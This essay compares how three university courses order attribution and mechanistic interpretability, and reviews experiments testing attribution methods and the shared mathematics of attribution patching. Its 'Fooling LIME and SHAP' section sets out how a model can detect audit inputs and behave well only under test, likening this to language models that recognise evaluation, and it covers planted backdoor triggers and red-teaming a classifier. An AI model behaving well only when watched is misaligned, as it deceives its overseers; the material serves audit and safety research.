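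Cambridge now teaches more of both subjects but states less clearly how one leads to the other. Under the old objectives, students had to explain how feature importance relates to cooperative game theory and which limitations of feature-based methods concept learning overcomes. The second objective gave them an explicit reason to move from scoring inputs to examining a network's activations. In the new version, they only have to understand concept learning.

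Starting with attribution lets students debug a network early. In Cambridge's first practical, students use SHAP and saliency methods on a misbehaving network that the instructions, *L193* (Jamnik, Shams and Espinosa Zarlenga, 2025), describe as "very good at hiding its flaws". Marks depend almost entirely on analysis and understanding rather than coding. Students can attempt this small version of a model audit in the first half of the course, because Cambridge assumes familiarity with transformers only in the second half. The advantage is limited, though, because Cambridge also strongly recommends that students arrive with some experience of deep networks.

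Studying attribution early could also make patching easier to understand. The Cambridge slides give three ways to corrupt an activation: set it to zero, set it to its average, or take its value from another input. A student who has chosen a baseline input for integrated gradients has already seen these options and knows that the choice can change the answer.

The drawback of this order is that mechanistic interpretability comes late. In 2025–26, Cambridge planned to hand out the project papers at the end of week 1, but the two mechanistic lectures fell in week 6 of an eight-week term. A student who wanted to work on circuits therefore had to pick the topic before the course had taught it, or wait and start late. For students who want more mechanistic practice, Cambridge marks ARENA's curriculum, which has no unit on LIME or SHAP, as "highly recommended".

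### Stanford: attribution as a check on the inputs

Stanford University (2026) first taught CS221M, a course on mechanistic interpretability, in spring 2026. The course description highlights probing, steering, causal abstraction and sparse autoencoders and doesn't mention attribution, but attribution is the first method taught. After an introduction and a review of language models, the third lecture covers behavioural analysis and input attribution. Probes follow two days later, and causal methods the week after.

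Huang's *Behavioral Analysis and Input Attribution* (2026) starts with the gap between performance and competence. A model can score well on a test set without solving the task in the intended way. Huang suggests checking whether the model's algorithm at least depends on the right input features before asking what that algorithm is.

The main tool for this check is a minimal pair, which is two inputs that differ in one feature. Changing a background feature should not change the answer, while changing a causal feature should change it in a predictable way. In one of Huang's examples, a model reads a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answers that Tesla moved to Prague in 1880. When researchers add a sentence about someone else who moved to Chicago in 1881, the model answers "Chicago". The model fails the test because the added sentence is a background feature.

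In the accompanying notebook, students design minimal pairs to test whether a language model solves exam questions or remembers them from its training data. One question asks for the degree of the field extension Q(√2, √3, √18) over Q, which measures how much the three roots add to the rational numbers. The answer is 4, because √18 is 3√2 and adds nothing new. Replacing √18 with √12, which is 2√3, leaves the answer at 4, while replacing it with √5 raises the answer to 8. A model that had memorised the original question might answer 4 in both cases, so only the second change would reveal the memorisation, provided that 8 is among the options.

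Huang then presents gradient times input as a way to approximate such a comparison without running the second input. For an input x and a reference x′, the approximation is

f(x) − f(x′) ≈ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where the slopes come from x alone. With x′ = 0, each term in the sum is a feature's gradient-times-input score. Huang then shows the flat-slope failure that Sundararajan and colleagues described, and introduces integrated gradients as the remedy.

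Attribution takes up only six of the 45 slides. They leave out LIME, SHAP and randomisation tests, so students see one family of methods and one way it fails. That is far less than Cambridge offers, but it prepares students well for the rest of the course. Activation patching also compares two runs on closely matched prompts, and Stanford returns to how to design such pairs in week 5. Stanford's slides on causal methods go on to cover steering and causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a component. A CS221M student can write a pair of prompts, check which words affect the answer, and within about a week start looking for the components that produce the difference. In Cambridge's order, those steps are several weeks apart.

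Stanford's material can be taught in a different order. In *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, a guest lecture for another Stanford course, Huang (2025) listed probing before attribution and put causal intervention last. At the depth of a single lecture, probing and attribution seem teachable in either order, which counts against treating either as a prerequisite for the other.

Stanford University's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* assigns 25% of the grade to participation and 75% to a project in which students re-implement and explain a key figure from a published paper. A student could get full marks without using attribution again, so the grades won't show whether the early lecture helped.

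### Northeastern: attribution after patching and probes

Neural Mechanics is a research course in which interdisciplinary teams study how language models represent concepts from fields such as law, music and biology. Each team includes a doctoral student from the field it studies, computer scientists and a mentor from the Bau Lab (Northeastern University, 2026). Each week has one session on methods and another on the teams' projects. The course covers steering in week 2, activation patching in week 5, probes in week 6, attribution in week 7 and circuits in week 8.

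Northeastern University's students meet gradient-based scores before week 7, but for internal components. *Week 5* introduces attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching an activation by multiplying its gradient by the difference between its clean and corrupted values. This is Huang's approximation applied to activations instead of inputs. Students can therefore compare the estimate with the measured effect of patching before they apply gradients to the words of a prompt.

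The Bau Lab notes for week 7 cover a wide range of attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, and set aside half of the week for scepticism. They describe three kinds of test:

- In a randomisation test, students recompute the scores on a model with random weights, or on one trained with random labels. The scores should change.
- To test attention as an explanation, researchers look for very different attention patterns that give the same output. If these exist, the attention weights alone don't explain the prediction.
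- In a retraining test, researchers delete the highest-scoring features from the training data and train the model again. Accuracy should fall further than it does after they delete random features.

A validation checklist makes these tests routine. Students should compare at least two or three independent methods, investigate any disagreement, and check that the scores do better than random selection or simple word frequency. Bau Lab also advises them to write down their predictions before running a method and to have collaborators judge the results blind. Both practices would be just as useful for sparse autoencoders or circuits.

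The notes' sample code for the randomisation test also needs checking, because it only confirms that the two sets of scores differ by more than a tiny amount. If the trained model gave two words scores of 0.40 and 0.35, and the random model gave them 0.41 and 0.34, the code would report a pass, although the two pictures would look the same. Comparing the rankings of the words would be a better test. A student who copied the code without thinking could tick the first box on the checklist with a method that ignores what the model has learned.

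### The pun exercise

In the week 7 exercise, students identify which words in a pun lead the model to treat it as a pun. The exercise has three parts and should take an hour.

1. Students choose ten puns that the model clearly recognises, judging by the probe from their earlier work. They use the probe's pun score as the output to explain.
2. They score every token with integrated gradients, gradient times input, and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers to trace them back to the input. They compare the rankings and look for patterns, such as high scores on punchlines.
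3. They remove the three highest-scoring tokens and see whether the pun score falls, then remove low-scoring tokens and check that it stays about the same. Finally, they plot each token's attribution score against the effect of removing it.

This exercise depends on Northeastern's order, because students need a probe before they can explain its output. When students at Cambridge and Stanford reach attribution, they can ask which words led to a model's answer, while Northeastern's students can ask which words led the model to represent a sentence as a pun, regardless of what it then writes. Safety researchers similarly want to know what triggers a probe that monitors a model for deceptive intent. If a pun probe had learned to detect semicolons instead of puns, attribution could reveal that, much as LIME revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers.

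The third part has a weakness. Bau Lab tells students that a low correlation in the final plot may mean the attribution is unfaithful, and it repeatedly calls ablation "ground truth". But it also lists unnatural inputs as a problem with ablation in its table comparing methods, and warns elsewhere that a model's behaviour on such inputs may not reflect its normal operation. If so, ablation has errors of its own, and a low correlation doesn't show whether the attribution or the ablation is wrong.

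One of the course's puns illustrates the problem: "Time flies like an arrow; fruit flies like a banana". Removing the second "flies" destroys the pun but leaves "fruit like a banana", which is barely a clause, so the probe's score could fall for either reason. Bau Lab suggests replacing words with plausible alternatives instead, and the week 5 exercise has a matching sentence in which fruit "falls like a stone". Replacement preserves the grammar, but the result depends on the chosen alternative, just as integrated gradients depend on the baseline.

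Ablation can mislead even when every input is natural. Suppose that a sentence contains two clues and either is enough:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1·x2

This function equals 1 if at least one feature is present. At (1, 1), removing one feature doesn't change the output, so both ablation scores are 0. Gradient times input also gives 0 for each feature, while integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) give 0.5 each. As with the earlier two-feature function, the methods measure different things, so students who treated ablation as ground truth would wrongly conclude that gradient times input was right and integrated gradients were wrong.

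Northeastern's students are well prepared to notice this because in week 5 they learn to test separately whether a component is necessary and whether it is sufficient. Here, each clue is sufficient but neither is necessary. Students who start with attribution would need to learn the difference between necessary and sufficient during the exercise.

### What the class covered

Sarti's guest lecture for week 7, *Attribution, Tracing Influence to Inputs and Model Components*, differed from the notes. It took up nearly 90 minutes of a 100-minute session, so the class can't have done the hour-long exercise in that session. Sarti discussed the dispute over attention and two measures of faithfulness, but not randomisation or retraining tests. One measure is how far the prediction drops without the important words, and the other is how well it holds up with only those words.

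Sarti told students there was no consensus on how to combine gradients into a score for each word, or what baseline to use for text. Bau Lab's notes give the top accuracy rating to a variant of integrated gradients whose path stays close to real words, but Sarti said an approach of this kind was not much better than the standard one. Sarti also thought the axioms behind integrated gradients, which Huang teaches at Stanford, matter little in practice.

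Sarti's examples show how to use an attribution method without trusting it. In one, a small language model correctly agrees that 3 plus 3 equals 6, but the numbers get some of the lowest scores in the prompt. The low scores suggest that the model may be responding to the form of the question and ignoring the sum. Sarti tests this hypothesis by asking the model whether 3 plus 3 equals 7, and it says yes again.

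In another example, a model completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". "From" gets the highest score because it determines that a verb ending in "-ing" must follow, while "dog", surprisingly, has the least effect. When researchers explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", "dog" becomes important and "from" hardly matters, because it suits both verbs equally. Students who had already trained probes and patched activations would recognise the lesson, since those methods also depend on choosing carefully what to measure.

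Sarti recommends using attribution before patching. When a prompt contains several retrieved documents, patching every position in every layer would take a lot of compute. Attribution can pick out the few words that seem to drive an answer, so the researcher can patch the activations at only those positions. Bau Lab's notes suggest a similar workflow. Northeastern therefore teaches the methods in roughly the reverse of the order it advises students to use them in, while Stanford's teaching order is closer to the workflow. Both orders make sense, because Stanford's students can follow the steps as they learn them, and Northeastern's students already know how they will use the words that attribution picks out.

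It is harder to tell how much of the written material on scepticism reached the students. The week 7 notes refer students to a "Full Skepticism" session in week 10, but the published schedule has a workshop and feedback day that week. Northeastern University's *Week 10*, a separate set of notes, is titled "Human Understanding & Self-Description", and its second part covers randomisation tests, comparisons with random baselines, and another validation checklist. Even Northeastern University's *Week 0* has two outlines of the course, one placing attribution among the methods of weeks 5–8 and the other among the advanced topics of weeks 9–11.

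Students had heard about methods failing before they reached attribution. Week 6 covers the pitfalls of probes, and in that week's class Bau (2026), whose lab runs the course, referred to a "personal lesson of how to do probing wrong". If the main reason for teaching attribution first is to make students sceptical early, a course can also do that with probes, which safety researchers already use.

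Northeastern invites students to join a study of the course's learning outcomes, but it doesn't appear to have published any findings. A study of this one class could show whether students improved, but it would provide little evidence about order, since every team followed the same sequence with close support from mentors. To compare orders, Northeastern could teach attribution before patching and probes to half the teams, then give every team the same unfamiliar model to investigate. The pun exercise would have to change for the teams that started with attribution, because they wouldn't yet have a probe to explain.

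## Experiments that tested attribution methods

The tests in Northeastern's checklist come from papers published in 2018 and 2019. Their experiments used image classifiers and small text models, while safety researchers today mostly study large language models. But the test designs can still be used on current models, and the papers give a course concrete cases in which a convincing explanation was wrong.

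### Randomised weights and randomised labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first test used Inception v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They replaced its weights with random numbers one block at a time, starting at the output, and compared the saliency maps with the originals after each of 17 steps. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing).

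A second test used a small network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which computes a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and GradCAM maps together. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which has no access to the model.

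Integrated gradients had a mixed result, although Bau Lab's notes list it as a pass. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the pixel ranking stayed close to the original, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Gradient times input behaved the same way.

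A linear model with three features shows how this can happen. The model computes w·x, with input x = (5, 1, 0) and weights w = (1, −2, 3). Gradient times input gives the scores (5, −2, 0). With the random weights (−3, 2, −1), the scores become (−15, 2, 0). Ranked by absolute value, the features keep the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, but when signs are included the order reverses and the correlation is −1. Over many pixels with random signs, the signed correlation would be near zero. The first input is large enough to dominate the product under either set of weights, and the third feature scores zero under any model because its input is zero. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect in images, where the structure of the input dominates the gradient.

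This mechanism also makes the test's result depend on the task. The background pixels of an MNIST image are zero, so gradient times input can highlight only the digit, whatever the network has learned. Some of the similarity between the two maps therefore comes from the images. Adebayo and colleagues saw the effect most clearly on sparse images like these, and the same method could do better on the test with photographs that have busy backgrounds.

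The similarity measure matters in more recent work too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the randomisation test on a newer image classifier and found more similarity with Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than with rank correlation. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test can't support that conclusion. A procedure that turned the weights into a pattern of random dots would also pass, because new weights would give new dots. Passing rules out one kind of failure but is weak evidence of faithfulness.

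Adebayo and colleagues said that a method that fails their tests is unsuitable for debugging a model, but might still reveal something about the architecture. They described their paper as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". They did not test LIME or SHAP. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied both tests to networks that locate objects in a picture.

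### Removing the important pixels and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether attribution methods find pixels that matter. They ranked the pixels in every training and test image by attribution score and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. Then they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images. They did this for 18 methods on three datasets and trained five networks for each setting.

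The retraining takes a lot of compute, but it fixes a flaw in deleting pixels and measuring the drop in accuracy. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels without retraining, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. With retraining, it fell only to 63.53%. Most of the original drop came from showing the network images unlike any it had trained on. The ablations in Northeastern's pun exercise have the same problem.

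These are the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradients | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41% |

Three standard methods did worse than chance. The two successful methods compute scores for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared scores. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, did no better than chance.

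Two errors about this experiment are easy to repeat in class. Bau Lab's notes say that networks kept about 64% accuracy after losing the 90% of pixels ranked most important, but that figure comes from removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues also write that the three standard methods did worse than random removal at every level, but their own results show Guided Backprop doing slightly better on all three datasets when 10% of pixels were removed. On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, removing the pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy to 58.47%, compared with 60.11% for random removal.

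The benchmark's deeper limitation is that the retrained network is a different model. Its accuracy shows how much the removed pixels revealed about the label, which may not match what the original network used. On Birdsnap, VarGrad applied to Guided Backprop gave the best result, cutting accuracy to 5.20%, although Guided Backprop failed the randomisation test. Both results can hold because a map that always outlines the bird would highlight pixels that reveal a lot about the label, even if the map did not depend on what the network had learned.

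The shape of the removed regions also affects the results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. A 224-by-224 image that keeps a random 10% of its pixels still has about 5,000, as many as a 71-by-71 thumbnail, so a new network can often fill in the gaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in this benchmark. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) repeated the test on small images and found that GradCAM did much better than most methods, which this bias may partly explain because GradCAM's maps are coarse. Integrated gradients did poorly in that test too, despite satisfying completeness.

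### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights set how much each word's representation contributes to the next step of a network's computation. They are easy to plot, and researchers often presented them as importance scores. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this interpretation on a variety of language tasks. They found that attention weights were frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based importance scores, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) notes that Jain and Wallace used simple recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time.

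The second result can arise, for example, with a film review that contains the words "brilliant" and "moving". Suppose each of these words has a value of 1, every other word has a value of 0, and the output is the average of these values weighted by attention. Weights of 0.8 on "brilliant" and 0.1 on "moving" give an output of 0.9. Swapping the two weights also gives 0.9, but the picture now makes "moving" look most important.

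In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, separately from the parameters that compute them. A trained network uses the same parameters for every review, so it might never produce the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed testing attention patterns by using them in a simple second network. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the artificial patterns performed less reliably than the learned ones.

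They also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. In the film example, both pictures highlight a word that supports the prediction, so their disagreement doesn't make either of them false. A low correlation also doesn't show which of the two measures is wrong, as in the pun exercise. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes later work on both sides of the debate, including an argument that whether attention counts as an explanation depends heavily on the language task.

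*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives students a cleaner example, from a language model. It studies why a model sometimes produces a word that the prompt has told it not to use. In cases with strong pressure to produce the word, the model's attention was nearly the same whether it failed or obeyed. Average attention was 0.011 on the forbidden word and 0.006 on "Do not" when it failed, and 0.012 and 0.006 when it obeyed. Someone who plotted only the failures could easily conclude that the model failed because it attended to the forbidden word and neglected the "Do not".

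These figures are averages over attention heads and layers, so they could hide a few decisive heads. *Semantic Gravity Wells* also warns that attention shows where information can flow, but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching on individual heads would be a sensible next step.

### Models built to deceive LIME and SHAP

Neither the randomisation tests nor the retraining benchmark covered LIME and SHAP. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on both. In its scenario, a company wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier and must let a regulator query it. Many of the altered inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP generate look nothing like real data. For example, adding noise to every column of a table could produce a defendant with 2.7 prior convictions. A classifier that recognises such inputs can behave well on them while discriminating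 against real people.

The attack has three parts:

1. A biased classifier f makes decisions from race or gender alone.
2. A harmless classifier ψ uses a feature unrelated to race or gender.
3. A detector, trained on real records and altered copies of them, sends records that look real to f and all others to ψ.

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida (the COMPAS dataset), statistics on 1,994 US communities, and 1,000 German loan applications. The table shows how often the attack made another feature rank as most important instead of the sensitive one when ψ used a single feature, and how often the disguised classifier agreed with f on held-out records.

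| Data | LIME deceived | Agreement with f | SHAP deceived | Agreement with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loans | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the coefficient for a meaningless feature went from 0 to 0.42. Changing LIME's kernel width didn't prevent this. The attack was less effective against SHAP, partly because SHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total. When ψ combined two meaningless features, the attack succeeded for 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. Hiding from SHAP also changed the disguised classifier's output, which differed from f's for a quarter of the communities.

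LIME's scores accurately described how the classifier treated LIME's own altered inputs, but it was a mistake to assume that the classifier treated real people the same way. A regulator could have caught this without any explanation method by counting the decisions for each race in real records, where outcomes would have split completely by race. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to defend LIME and SHAP against the attack.

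Of these experiments, this one has the closest parallel in safety research. A language model that can detect when it is being tested could also behave well in the test and badly elsewhere. A student who has built the attack on loan data will understand why passing an audit may be only weak evidence of how a model behaves outside it.

LIME and SHAP can also mislead without an attack. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested the features that the two methods ranked highest on three income and credit datasets. They changed one feature to see whether the prediction could flip, then held it fixed and changed the others. The top features were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. On two of the datasets, changing features outside the top three flipped predictions more easily than changing any one of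 the top three. For a model that predicted hospital admissions, LIME ranked patients' main complaints highest and SHAP ranked demographics highest, so an analyst's conclusion would have depended on the choice of tool.

### A planted trigger and a blank image

In most of these experiments, nobody knew which features the model used. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* by training a ResNet-50 to misclassify images that contained certain patches. For example, a smiley-face emoji made it label almost any picture a bullfrog, so an attribution method that explains the bullfrog label should highlight the emoji. The patches worked on at least 85% of the images they were meant to affect.

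Casper and colleagues ran 16 methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on 100 images with patches. They compared each map with a correct one, set to 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and measured the average difference per pixel. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but all except occlusion, the 2013 method of covering parts of the picture, usually did worse than an all-zero image.

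This poor result depends heavily on the scoring. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers about 8.2% of a 224-by-224 image, so a blank map has an average error of 0.082. A map with a value of 1 everywhere on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else would make the emoji easy to spot, but its average error is 0.092, so it scores worse than the blank map.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a map that does worse than a blank one can still be informative, because it can point a person to the trigger without covering it exactly. But they add that the blank map is a weak baseline, since a map that highlighted only a single pixel of the patch would beat it.

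A later version of the paper, retitled *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, scored each map by its correlation with the correct one. By that measure, the faint-background map gets a perfect score, and a blank map has no score because its values don't vary. Occlusion still did best and was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. LIME, plain gradients and a sampling method for Shapley values beat the detector by a modest margin on average. Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP did not.

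The better scoring therefore removes the blank-image result, but most methods still look weak. In both versions, attribution can only highlight a trigger in an image that already contains it, so an engineer who doesn't know that emojis cause trouble may have no image with one to examine.

### A search that attribution helped

Attribution has also contributed to safety research. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt, then paid contractors to write injuries that it would miss. In one example the model missed, a character who is told to look at their hand asks what about it and gets the reply "It's your only one!", which implies that they have lost the other.

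The contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients and suggested replacements that would lower the model's injury score. They took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier without the tool and 13 minutes with it. After Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier on earlier failures, the averages rose to 44 and 26 minutes. Contractors also found the work much more frustrating without the tool.

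The experiment compared the whole tool with no tool, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from the highlighting. The suggested replacements may account for most of it. Casper and colleagues cite the project as a case where attribution helped find bugs, but point out that such uses have been limited to searching near an existing text. The highlighting only had to suggest a word to change, and the classifier's new score then showed whether the change had worked, so a misleading highlight wasted a little time but did no other harm.

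### Habits a course could teach

A result means little until students compare it with a null model, which shows what they would have seen if the method had found nothing. The right comparison varies: random weights for a saliency map, a random ranking for a list of important pixels, and the model's successes for an explanation of its failures. The comparison also has to be fair, as the blank image showed. Probes need the same kind of check, and researchers have since run random-network comparisons on sparse autoencoders.

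Students can test an attribution method against a known answer by training a trigger into a small model, or by writing a function whose correct scores they can work out by hand. Even a published formula may need this check. For a linear model, Adebayo and colleagues' paper gives integrated gradients that are half the correct size. For f(x) = 3x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the paper's formula gives 1.5, but completeness requires 3. A student could find this error in a minute, though it doesn't affect the paper's experiments.

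A plausible attribution map may not reflect what a network has learned. Guided Backprop produced a recognisable image of a bird even for a network with random weights. A good exercise would be to have students guess which maps came from a trained network and which from a random one before they see any numbers. The same caution applies to sparse autoencoder features with neat descriptions.

Most of these lessons don't require LIME or SHAP:

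| Experiment | What students need to know first | LIME or SHAP needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Gradient saliency | No |
| Remove and retrain | Any way to rank inputs, plus a lot of computing time | No |
| Attention in successes and failures | How attention works | No |
| Planted trigger | Occlusion | No |
| Search for adversarial text | Gradients for words | No |
| Deceptive classifier | How LIME and SHAP alter inputs | Yes |

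Gradient saliency takes a few minutes to explain to anyone who has trained a neural network, and occlusion takes less. An alignment course could therefore run the random-weights test in its first interpretability session and move on to patching in the next. The deceptive classifier needs more preparation, but students only have to know how LIME and SHAP generate altered inputs, not how Shapley values are derived. The attack itself needs only a small tabular dataset and a random forest to detect the altered inputs.

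## Shared mathematics and proven limits

The best technical argument for teaching attribution first is that mechanistic methods use some of the same mathematics. A student who has computed gradient times input already knows the formula behind a standard tool for finding circuits. But students could also learn the shared mathematics by first applying it inside the network.

### The same operations on features, data and components

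Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that three research communities have developed similar methods separately. One scores input features, another scores training examples, and the third scores components of the network. All three perturb something and watch the output, take gradients, or fit a linear approximation:

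| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one item | Occlusion | Leave one example out and retrain | Activation patching |
| Average over subsets | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| First-order gradient | Gradient times input | Dot product of training and test gradients | Attribution patching |
| Linear fit | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The last row has the closest parallels. Datamodels applies LIME's regression to subsets of the training data, retraining the network on each subset. COAR applies the same regression to model components and predicts the effect of removing several of them by adding up their scores.

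Zhang and colleagues also use the comparison to look for gaps. They suggested trying methods based on second derivatives on components, since such methods existed only for features and training data. Zhang and Wang (2026) have since built one for components in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, so the comparison pointed to something useful.

Other parallels are looser. Zhang and colleagues group integrated gradients with path patching because both follow a path, but the first path is between two inputs and the second is through the network's connections. They acknowledge that the definitions differ, and that sparse autoencoders don't fit their three categories. Probes don't fit well either, because a probe's accuracy is not a share of the model's output. A student could therefore learn the whole table without learning about two of the main methods in alignment courses. The table is also not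 a reason to start with the first column rather than the last.

### From patching to gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation the researcher wants to test. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a way to estimate all of these effects at once. Let a be an activation in the run under study, a + δ its value in the other run, and M the quantity the researcher measures, such as the difference between the logits (raw scores) of two answers. The exact effect of the patch is

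Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A Taylor expansion around a gives

Δ = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Two forward passes supply both values of every activation, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every attention head at every position would take 120,000 runs, and Nanda estimates that the approximation is about 30,000 times faster.

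The estimate is exact for the toy networks A and B because each output is linear in the patched activation when everything else stays fixed. In network A, the output x1 + h has a slope of 1 in h, and noising lowers h from 1 to 0, so the estimate is −1. In network B, the slope in u is x1 = 1, and noising lowers u from 2 to 1, so the estimate is again −1. The estimate for denoising u is 0 because the slope, x1, is 0 in the corrupted run.

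The approximation is less accurate in real networks. Nanda found it decent for small activations, such as the outputs of attention heads, but bad for the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimated effects of edges, the connections between components, correlated fairly weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were roughly twice as large.

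Nanda recommends using the method for a first search, then doing real patching on the top candidates. In such a search, a false negative is worse than a false positive, because a false positive only leads to one unnecessary patch, whereas the researcher may never look again at a component the search missed.

### When the gradient is flat

Flat gradients produce false negatives. The function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to show this for inputs works equally well with a hidden unit h as its argument:

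f(h) = 1 − ReLU(1 − h)

Suppose h is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value lowers f from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the slope at h = 2 is 0, so attribution patching gives 0 × (0 − 2) = 0, and the unit drops to the bottom of the ranking. If the clean value is patched into the corrupted run instead, the slope at h = 0 is 1 and the estimate is 1 × (2 − 0) = 2, twice the true effect of 1.

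Averaging the slope along the way fixes both errors. Between 2 and 0, the slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, so the average is ½ and the estimate is ½ × (0 − 2) = −1. In general, with h′ as the corrupted value,

(h′ − h) · ∫₀¹ f′(h + α(h′ − h)) dα = f(h′) − f(h)

This is integrated gradients with a hidden unit in place of the input and the unit's corrupted value as the baseline. The sign is reversed because patching measures the change towards the baseline. The equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus and also the completeness property for a single unit.

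It also shows that averaging gradients is a slow way to study one unit. A single patched run gives the right-hand side directly, while the left-hand side needs a gradient at every step. Averaging gradients saves time only when the same gradients can be reused for thousands of components.

Attention can saturate in the same way. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words and scores the first 10 higher than the second. The first word gets 99.995% of the attention, and the slope of that share with respect to the score gap is about 0.000045. If the other prompt reverses the scores, the gap changes by −20 and almost all the attention moves to the second word, but the first-order estimate of the change in the first word's share is only −0.0009. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified saturated attention as one cause of false negatives in attribution patching, along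 with positive and negative effects that cancel.

### Averaged gradients in circuit discovery

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small with the first-order formula, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) call essentially identical to gradient times input with a baseline. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduces their method, EAP-IG, which uses the same model runs to score every edge. It blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several steps, runs the model on each blend, averages the gradients at each edge, and multiplies that average by the difference in activation. Five steps were enough in practice.

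EAP-IG differs from the toy calculation because it blends the prompts rather than the hidden unit. If h rises in proportion to the blend, its values at the five steps are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is −0.8. If h rises with the square of the blend, it stays below 1 for 71% of the path, and with many steps the estimate approaches −1.41. Completeness therefore doesn't hold for individual hidden units in EAP-IG. The researcher would still notice the unit with either estimate.

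Hanna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, using pairs of prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", which call for "are" and "is". They kept the highest-scoring edges, replaced the activations on all other edges with their values from the corrupted prompt, and measured how much of the original performance remained. A score of 1 means all of it remained, and 0 means the model did no better than on the corrupted prompt.

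EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat EAP's on all six tasks. EAP's circuits failed completely at matching verbs to subjects until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP-IG led by at least 0.2 at every circuit size on naming countries from their capitals. But both methods levelled off at about 0.6 on identifying who receives an object, when scored by logit difference, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

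EAP-IG didn't consistently estimate the patching effects with less error than EAP, either. But its scores correlated better with the true effects, and it ranked the few most important edges more accurately, which seems to be what matters for finding a circuit.

Researchers were still using EAP-IG in 2026. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) applies it to language models that overstate their confidence, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) to editing a model's knowledge. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describe it as a remedy for near-zero gradients at the clean prompt.

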